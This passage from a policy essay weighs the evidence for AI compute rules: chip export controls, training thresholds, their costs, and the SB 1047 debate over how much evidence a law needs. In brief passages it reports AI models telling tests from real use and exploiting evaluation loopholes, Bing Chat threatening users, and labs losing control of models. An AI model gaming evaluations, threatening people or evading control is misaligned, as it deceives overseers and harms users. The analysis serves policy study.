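Counting only legal sales causes the opposite error, because it misses the smuggled and rented chips that Chinese companies use. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips.

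Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence of smuggling from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value at stake at $11 billion or more in 2026. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells detailed versions of these data. The public figures can't fully separate smuggled chips from legal shipments.

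Renting compute abroad probably adds more to China's supply than smuggling chips does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centers and another 7% from smuggling (reported in The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

A November 2026 rule tries to stop the renting. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), it is meant to prevent companies from circumventing the controls through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data center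 later begins to serve such customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers.

Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks there suspended loans for data centers with Chinese tenants, according to Nanos and colleagues. These reactions are unusually clear evidence that a compute rule changed companies' behavior. Whether the rule also slows Chinese developers depends on what they use instead.

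A rough calculation shows the possible size of the effect. Of every 100 units of China's expected compute, take 33 as rented and 7 as smuggled. Suppose the new rule ends four-fifths of the renting and half of the smuggling, and nothing replaces them. China then loses 30 units. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, developers with 70% of the compute reach that capability later by

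ln(1/0.7) / ln(3) ≈ 0.32 years,

or about four months. Extra Chinese chips would shorten the delay. By the same formula, a control would have to cut compute tenfold to cause a delay of two years. The calculation assumes that capability depends only on compute and methods, but it suggests why even a large reduction in chips may produce a modest lag.

Company statements about shortages are weaker evidence, because nearly everyone making them has a stake. Huang argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, which was also an argument for selling more of his own chips. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes Chinese analysts who expect the curbs to speed up the switch to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which would like Washington to think the controls backfire. One of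 the quoted analysts, Xiang Ligang, nevertheless said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". His remark deserves more weight because it doesn't serve that interest.

### What a capability lag can show

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. A four-month lag means the best open models now perform as well as the best closed models did four months ago.

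| What the test measured | Who measured it, and when | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks | AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two general figures, from Epoch AI's index of many tests, are too close together to show a trend. The cyber figures are harder to compare because the two organizations use different tests. AISI found a narrower gap in mid-2026 than in 2025, based on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the later estimate, for GLM-5.3.

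The lag also depends on the task, which the range of four to seven months doesn't show. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out.

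Open models may lag further behind than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag could be closer to eight months. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

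None of these lags proves that export controls held Chinese developers back, because similar gaps can have other causes. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. In the table that Epoch AI published with its four-month estimate, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. That gap of about 9 points is slightly larger than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026. Export controls can't have caused it, since OpenAI made both models and chose to give away the weaker one and sell the stronger.

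Chinese developers may also be behind because they have less money, or less experience with very large training runs. Xiang attributed the gap to the cost of large training clusters. Distillation from American models helps them catch up, but it may also make the gap uneven. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. A student model might learn a teacher's general abilities from its answers but miss skills that the teacher rarely displays.

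A small lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead. The effect of the controls is the difference between the observed lag and the lag that would have existed without them, and we can measure only the first.

By keeping chips scarce, the controls could stop Chinese companies from doing very large training runs, but they can't easily stop runs the size of Kimi K2.5's. Scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can try and how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do that in about 17 days, and several Chinese companies now have that many H200s. The same cluster would need about four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the speculative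 estimate for training the American model Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute.

According to Global Times, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to limit distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If both measures take effect at once and the gap widens, nobody will be able to tell from the gap alone which measure was responsible.

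### When a delay prevents harm

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fix 100 a month. If an equally good open model appears after four months, attackers find 600 flaws still open. If export controls or other measures stretch the lag to seven months, attackers find 300. But if nobody fixes anything, attackers find all 1,000 in either case, and the extra three months only delay the attacks.

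Some harms continue at a steady rate, so delaying them reduces the total even if defenses never improve. If an open model would help criminals steal an extra $1 billion a month through fraud, a three-month delay prevents $3 billion in losses. But if a group intends to cause a single catastrophe, like an engineered epidemic, as soon as it has the necessary help, a delay prevents deaths only if something changes in the meantime, such as better screening of DNA orders, an arrest or a new vaccine.

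The value of a delay depends on how fast the relevant defense can improve. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, although many small businesses will not install the update for months. If a law on DNA screening takes three years to pass and apply, a seven-month delay provides only about a fifth of the time needed. Chip controls are therefore more likely to reduce harm from cyberattacks than from pathogens, unless governments have already begun work on biological defenses.

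### How many models the training thresholds cover

Thresholds on training compute have produced less evidence than chip controls, partly because outsiders can't easily see which models they cover. By estimates from April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected how those numbers would grow. It estimates the total compute available for AI each year, allocates part of it to training, and divides that part among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

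| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

If the first number grew at a constant rate from 30 to 165, it would be about 65 at the end of 2026. That figure is hard to check because Epoch AI's table has no training estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026.

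The number of models above the threshold also differs from the number whose developers have legal duties. European law doesn't apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models under that law. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, which would add to the total. The forecast doesn't adjust for any of these differences.

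The increase is mainly a staffing problem for regulators. An office that can examine 30 models thoroughly would have about a fifth as much time for each if there were 165. A relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, according to the forecast. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, which would also reduce the number of models covered.

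A higher threshold would miss more of the models that matter, though, and the current one already misses some. Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150.0. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but it has to learn of the model by means other than the threshold.

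The European duties have had little time to change anything. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the duties began, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The most visible response so far is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. But all three signers had published safety policies before the duties applied, so the existence of those policies isn't evidence that the law changed what they do. It would be much better evidence if a company had added a test or delayed a release because a European official asked it to.

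The American evidence is also limited. Ansari argues that the 2023 executive order showed a government can administer compute reporting, but nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to deceive.

### What the rules cost and who pays

The largest published cost estimates concern chip sales, and they conflict. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia said the rule would not affect its total revenue because it has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. Neither source is neutral, since Jefferies sells advice to investors and Nvidia wants to reassure them.

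If export rules stop Nvidia from shipping $50 billion of chips to Southeast Asia but it sells them to American companies instead, its revenue stays the same. The loss then falls on the data centers in Malaysia or Singapore that borrowed money to buy chips they will not receive. Even if Nvidia did lose $50 billion in revenue, the cost to society would be smaller, because the company would save the cost of making the chips.

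Export controls can also provoke retaliation. In December 2024, China responded to wider American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and extended the suspension a year later, but after the November 2026 rule its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. A lasting ban would impose costs on American manufacturers that estimates of lost chip sales don't include.

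Reporting and testing duties cost much less. Their cost can be estimated from some known prices and a guess at staffing. Suppose a developer runs two trials a year like the $1.9 million laboratory trial, pays for one $2.9 million set of biology questions, and employs 30 people at $400,000 each to test models and write reports. It would spend about $19 million a year, and ten such developers would spend about $190 million. The largest developers already do much of this work voluntarily, so a law would add less than the total.

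A cost of $19 million is a heavier burden for smaller companies. It is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales but almost 4% for one with $500 million, the threshold at which the heavier duties in California and New York begin. Those revenue thresholds protect startups, but rules with high fixed costs still make it harder for a medium-sized company to challenge the leaders.

Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of compute governance. Cost estimates rarely include these risks because they have no market price. A government that could switch off chips remotely to stop a dangerous training run could also switch off those of a political opponent or a foreign competitor. Anyone who stole a register of large training runs would learn what each company was building.

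How much privacy customers lose depends on how a regulator looks for violations. Reporting a customer's total compute reveals little, but automatic monitoring reveals more. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody was trying to hide it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It flags 95 of the undeclared runs and 495 other jobs, which might be climate modeling or drug design, so 84% of its flags put innocent customers under suspicion.

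Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of compute from any rules and using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. They also warn that controls give people a reason to evade them, for instance by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. If export controls lead China to make its own advanced chips, the United States will have less influence over Chinese AI than it had before the controls, including over any future safety agreement.

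### How likely a disaster must be for a rule to pay

A government can compare these costs with a benefit it can't measure by asking how likely the disaster would have to be for the rule to be worth its price. If a rule costs C a year and removes a share r of the yearly chance of a disaster that would do harm H, it breaks even when that chance is

p = C / (r × H).

A rule that cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth would pay for itself if that chance exceeded 1% without the rule ($1 billion / (0.1 × $1 trillion)). The rule would prevent $3 billion of expected harm a year if the chance were 3%, but only $300 million if it were 0.3%.

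The share of risk a rule removes, r, is the hardest number to defend, and it differs greatly between a reporting rule and a training cap. A report prevents harm only if it reveals a danger that the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored, the regulator acts in time, and the action works. If the chances of these three steps are 20%, 50% and 30%, the rule removes 3% of the risk. A cap could remove a much larger share because it stops the dangerous model from being built, provided that developers everywhere obey it and the danger comes from models above the limit.

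The table uses the $200 million estimated above for the reporting rule and an invented $50 billion for the cap. Most of the cap's cost would be the lost value of the useful things larger models would have done.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even chance, $1 trillion disaster | Break-even chance, $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $0.2 billion | 3% | 0.67% a year | 0.067% a year |
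| Cap that everyone obeys | $50 billion | 50% | 10% a year | 1% a year |
| Cap that many developers evade | $50 billion | 10% | 50% a year | 5% a year |

Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic allow a rough comparison of these thresholds with expert opinion. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is close to the values American agencies use, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on a written test, so the increase due to AI would be 1.2 percentage points. Given that increase, the reporting rule would prevent $360 million of expected harm a year, well above its cost. If the whole risk were 0.3%, the rule would prevent at most $90 million a year and cost more than it saved. The cap would cost more than it saved in both cases.

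A reporting rule might also pay for itself by preventing less dramatic harms. A rule costing $200 million would need to prevent only 1.1% of the $18 billion a year in harm that Anterola and colleagues attribute to the best hacking models, or 8% if the lower figure of $2.5 billion is right.

People who favor a cap usually have a much worse disaster in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs and includes a permanent loss of human control among the dangers it should prevent. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. If losing control did $1,000 trillion of damage, a cap that everyone obeyed would break even at a one in 10,000 chance of that loss each year. Opponents can accept this arithmetic and still deny that anyone can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from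 one in a million.

They can also question the assumption that everyone would obey. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a credible pause needs limits built into hardware, a way to trace chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export, but admit that several of these aren't ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to enforce such limits would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. A program that began in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2035. Until then, a cap would rely mostly on inspections and companies' own reports, so the third row of the table may describe it better than the second.

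A cap could increase some risks, which would make r negative. It might push development toward countries with weaker safeguards, or deprive defenders of a model that would have found software flaws before attackers did. A reporting rule is less likely to backfire, and its reports could improve the estimate of p that a decision about a cap depends on.

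## How much evidence a law should need

A legislature can use a break-even figure to see how likely a disaster must be for a rule's expected benefits to equal its costs, but it must still decide how good the evidence for that likelihood has to be. Most of the arguments about this date from 2024, when California debated SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps against any such ability they found, and be able to shut down the models in their possession. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

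### Waiting for demonstrated harm

In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, their senior member, urged State Senator Scott Wiener to put aside his bill, SB 1047. She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, but said discrimination and misinformation were already harming Californians. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the internet trade association NetChoice, called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to kill large numbers of people.

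Lofgren cites the paper on open models by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues for the lack of evidence. The paper found too little research to characterize the marginal risk. That finding supports her sentence as written, but a reader could easily take her sentence to mean that researchers had looked for the danger and failed to find it.

Her point about the state of the science is harder to dismiss. SB 1047 tied developers' liability to federal guidance that didn't yet exist, and no standardized test could establish with confidence whether a model could cause a catastrophe. This left developers unsure how to comply and courts unsure whether a developer had complied. The objection holds even if the danger is real, because it concerns whether the rule would work.

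In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that the federal standards agency had already issued a detailed draft, and that a legislature that insists on complete standards will never legislate. As evidence of danger, he cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about their own products, and specialists who had tested models on biological weapons. In 2024 this evidence was mostly expert opinion, and the trials that RAND and OpenAI ran that year found no significant effect.

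Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for different reasons from this side's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it would burden large models doing harmless work and miss small specialized ones that might be just as dangerous. He wanted evidence that the rule covered the right models. Wiener, quoted in Gizmodo, answered that any suggestion the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects developers by training compute but mostly requires them to publish and report.

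Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) for keeping the existing law on computer systems and adding to it only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". He points to false alarms such as the one over GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people thought too dangerous to release. Far more powerful models have since been in use for years with, he says, minimal effects on security.

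Casado uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, while Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues use it to mean any risk that a technology adds. If AI added $26 billion a year to the losses from ordinary phishing and malware, the marginal risk would be large by their definition but zero by his, because those crimes already exist. A legislature that wants to know how much harm a rule would prevent needs the broader definition.

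Casado is also more lenient toward one compute rule, restrictions on chip exports. He thinks they have had "limited but likely positive outcomes" for the United States, but he offers no measurement. According to his firm's podcast, a16z, uncertainty about regulation already discourages open releases and pushes researchers toward Chinese models. Both judgments may be fair, but they are claims about cause and effect, so by the standard he sets for AI laws they need evidence too.

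Transformer explains that the basic difficulty with waiting for direct evidence of an AI catastrophe is that, ideally, there will never be any. A government can count cases of a frequent, moderate harm such as fraud before it legislates, but if it waits for demonstrated harm from a disaster that kills thousands, the law will come too late to prevent the first one.

### Evidence in proportion to the rule

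In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues argue that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They would require less evidence for less committal measures, including transparency requirements and perhaps a registry of capable models, and want those sooner. On the compute thresholds in European and American policy, they see "no solid evidence behind these numbers" and call for more rigorous studies.

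They also propose a blueprint that pairs responses with the conditions that would trigger them, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm. Transformer compares this to the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies have adopted. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must reliably keep users from getting that advice and protect the model from theft. People can agree on these responses even if they disagree about when, or whether, such a model will arrive.

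But the agreement has to exist beforehand. Transformer supposes that if legislators started only after a model had crossed the line, a law might take another 24 months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks 34 times as long by the time the law passed.

The proposal doesn't define which policies are highly committal or how much evidence is enough, so an opponent of any law can always say that the evidence falls short. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call the proposal's milestones "unworkably vague". The first milestone is a classification of AI risks, and they point out that a public database of such risks already existed.

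### Gaps in the evidence

Casper and colleagues' deeper objection is that the existing evidence isn't a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, so they find openly hostile statements about a group more easily than subtle associations that disadvantage the same people. Some systems also work well for a long time before they fail. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

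The industry also pays for much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

Selective disclosure limits what anyone can infer from a lack of public evidence. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would produce public evidence 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 5%. If companies keep most of what they know private, so that the public would hear only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 17%. The public apparently knew of about a third of OpenAI's losses of control, which is closer to the second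 case.

Some of the biases, however, can exaggerate danger. Journalists prefer striking incidents, and the experts who forecast the 2025 laboratory trial expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Casper and colleagues believe that the research favors AI's benefits over its harms, but they mainly cite what researchers value and who funds them. We can't infer from this how far, or even in which direction, the evidence on a particular risk is wrong.

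They are more convincing about what happens while a government waits. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent may use the documents in court. A company with no duty to test for a danger may therefore be legally safer if it never looks. Evidence then doesn't build up, so a government that postpones a reporting duty until it has evidence could wait indefinitely.

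### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues conclude that substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, need a different standard of evidence from process rules, such as duties to register or report. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule can produce the missing information.

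They defend compute thresholds on the same basis. They accept criticisms like Hooker's that compute can be a poor proxy for risk. They would want a rule that forbids certain uses to have a careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can change. But if developers only have to register models above the threshold, a bad proxy just means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable criteria.

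Both groups of researchers favor more transparency, so they are closer on reporting than their papers' titles suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, also favors "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". The remaining disagreement is whether to study the thresholds before relying on them, as Bommasani, Arora and colleagues would, or to adopt one now, as Casper and colleagues would. For a registration duty, adopting one now makes more sense, because a mistake is easy to correct and the registrations would provide data on how compute relates to test results.

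Some laws fit more than one class. SB 1047 had no licensing system, and *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. But a developer who found a dangerous ability would have had to act on it, which might have meant holding back the model. Even a duty to test can work like a ban. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, so requiring such a trial before release would impose a moratorium on every new model.

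Casper and colleagues give no measured costs for process rules. They argue that the burden is light, partly because the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. If so, the rules also add less, and mainly hold companies to promises they might otherwise break under competitive pressure. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of unnecessary registration negligible compared with the full list of large-scale AI risks. That cost should instead be compared with the part of those risks that registration would remove, which could be small. Registration is probably cheap enough to be justified even then, but independent testing costs far more and may not be justified for a medium-sized company.

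Some opponents fear that reporting will lead to bans. Hiscott thinks this unlikely, because a ban would require a different kind of law. But Hiscott underestimates how much a register would help with later restrictions, since a state that already knows who trains large models can enforce a cap on them much sooner. Casper and colleagues admit that regulations tend to grow, but answer that stricter rules would follow only if the reports persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer if the reports are balanced. If regulators collected incidents and dangerous test results but nothing on the models' benefits, the reports would be biased toward restriction even where the models did more good than harm.

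So far, American law has mostly moved toward looser rules. The federal reporting duties of 2023 lasted less than 15 months, and SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that reporting rules don't inevitably become stricter.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues see the demand for more evidence as an old industry tactic. The history is well documented, including in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but publicly they stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, a one-line warning on the packet, came in 1966.

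Those deaths were already happening, so the case against tobacco would have met even NetChoice's standard. The history of tobacco shows that an industry may keep demanding proof after researchers have provided it, but it gives little support for regulating a harm that nobody has yet observed.

The fossil-fuel comparison is closer. In 1968, before most of the damage had occurred, a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. But that forecast was based on tested physics and measurements of carbon dioxide, while forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no tested theory or comparable measurements.

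The ozone layer is the example that best supports Casper and colleagues' argument. They quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected any, which prompted people to check. This is a good precedent for a duty to look for a danger, which is most of what Casper and colleagues want.

These examples are also selected, because people remember them for dangers that turned out to be real, just as Casado remembers GPT-2 for a danger that turned out not to be. An industry facing regulation will probably ask for more proof whether its product is deadly or harmless, so we can learn almost nothing about the product from the request. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues say they are not attributing the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers.

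Casper and colleagues also accuse some researchers of conflicts of interest. They report that five of the 17 researchers behind the September 2024 proposal had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. Casado was more open about his position. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said, according to Fortune (2024), adding that he should have a voice but not drive the conversation.

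A financial interest matters when readers must take a claim on trust, such as Casado's assurance that powerful models have barely affected security. Readers can check for themselves the argument that a more costly rule needs better evidence, so its strength doesn't depend on who owns part of Databricks. The proposal also favors transparency requirements, which few would expect from a lobbyist. The group should still have disclosed the affiliations, because people with a stake can influence which questions a group asks or leaves out.

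### What counts as evidence

Newsom had asked for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". In their report for him, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count as evidence observed harm, historical comparison, modeling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Several of them, including Bommasani, had also signed the 2024 proposal, so people can demand strong evidence without requiring that someone has already been harmed.

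Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, likewise accepts theory and simulation if the methods are transparent, replicable and sound. He notes that public health has a formal system, GRADE, for scoring evidence before policymakers use it. AI policy has no system as mature, so people who agree on what counts as evidence can still disagree about how much it proves.

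The nuclear example is persuasive because physicists can predict the explosion from laws they have tested many times. AISI's network attack was also a simulation, but it included no defenders. The cybercrime risk model depended mostly on numbers its builders assumed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also cite o3's high score on a virology test, but in the laboratory trial, novices who could use o3 did no better at the core tasks than novices without AI.

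*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. But it finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If this continues, test evidence could get worse while a government waits for it to improve.

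### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature can make two errors: it can regulate a technology that would have been harmless, or fail to regulate one that does harm. Let C be the cost of the first error, which is the cost of an unnecessary rule. Let L be the cost of the second, which is the harm the rule would have prevented minus what the rule would have cost. If p is the probability that the technology is harmful, regulating is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

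p > C / (C + L).

If failing to prevent a harm would be nine times as bad as regulating unnecessarily, a 10% probability of harm is enough to justify a law. If the two errors would be equally bad, the legislature should act when the probability is above 50%. If an unnecessary law would be four times as bad as a missed harm, the probability should be at least 80%.

Both groups of researchers can accept this formula. The required probability rises with C, which is why Bommasani, Arora and colleagues ask for more evidence before a committal policy, and why Casper and colleagues ask for less before a process rule, for which C is small. They can still disagree about C and L for a particular law, but anyone who accepts the formula must require less evidence for a registration form than for a ban.

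A legislature can also wait to decide. Waiting is valuable if better evidence is coming and the delay does little damage. Suppose an unnecessary rule does 1 unit of damage a year, a harm the law fails to prevent does 4, and evidence will settle the matter in one year. The table compares acting today with waiting for that evidence, over ten years.

| Situation | Cost of acting now if the technology is harmless | Cost of waiting if it is harmful | Probability of harm needed to act now |
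|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators can repeal the rule, and a later rule would still stop the harm | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The rule's costs last ten years even if legislators repeal it | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| One year without the rule makes ten years of harm unavoidable | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Both the rule's costs and the harm last ten years | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A law needs less evidence if it would prevent irreversible harm, and more if the law itself would be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a rule that comes a year late can still help, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Early technical choices can also be hard to undo. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues describe how researchers warned about insecure computer systems long before 1988, when the Morris worm, a student's program, compromised 5 to 10% of all machines on the internet within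 a day. The weaknesses persisted as the network grew. A bad rule can become similarly hard to change once companies and agencies have organized themselves around it.

The case for waiting is strongest in the second row, but it depends on the evidence arriving. If the legislature will know no more next year than it does now, it is choosing between ten years with the rule and ten years without it. The possible costs are then 10 and 40, and the required probability falls from 71% to 20%. Anyone who asks the government to wait for evidence but opposes the reporting duties that would produce it therefore undermines the reason for waiting.

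### The standard for three compute rules

A reporting threshold imposes little burden, and legislators can repeal it. It also helps produce evidence worth waiting for before imposing anything stricter. A legislature therefore needs only a plausible way in which the models could cause serious harm, a threshold that covers most of the relevant models, and an agency that can understand the reports and act on them, rather than a demonstrated catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face meets the first requirement. Lofgren's complaint about immature standards applies to the third, but a legislature could partly address that complaint by starting with registration and incident reports, which depend less on reliable tests.

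An export control costs more, and a mistaken control and a mistaken sale are both hard to reverse. If controls lead China to build its own chip industry, China won't dismantle it when the controls end. If the United States sells the chips, it can't take them back, but they become obsolete within several years. The likely harm from a mistaken control therefore lasts longer than the harm from a mistaken sale, so an export control should need somewhat stronger evidence than the last row of the table.

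That evidence would have to show that the controls delay Chinese developers and that the delay prevents harm. The evidence of delay is mixed, and there is very little evidence that delay has prevented harm.

A training cap imposes the heaviest burden, and no study has identified a danger that is likely above a given limit and much less likely below it. Many supporters of a cap argue instead that the harm could be irreversible. If humans could permanently lose control of AI, the loss, L, is so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify a cap.

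The formula does give that answer, but it would also support an opposing policy if the disaster that policy was meant to prevent were large enough. An opponent of a cap could say that it might hand permanent power to a dictatorship that ignores it. To choose between the policies, a legislature has to know which disaster is more likely and how much the cap would change the probability of each. A larger possible loss lowers the probability needed to justify a law, but the legislature still needs evidence about that probability.

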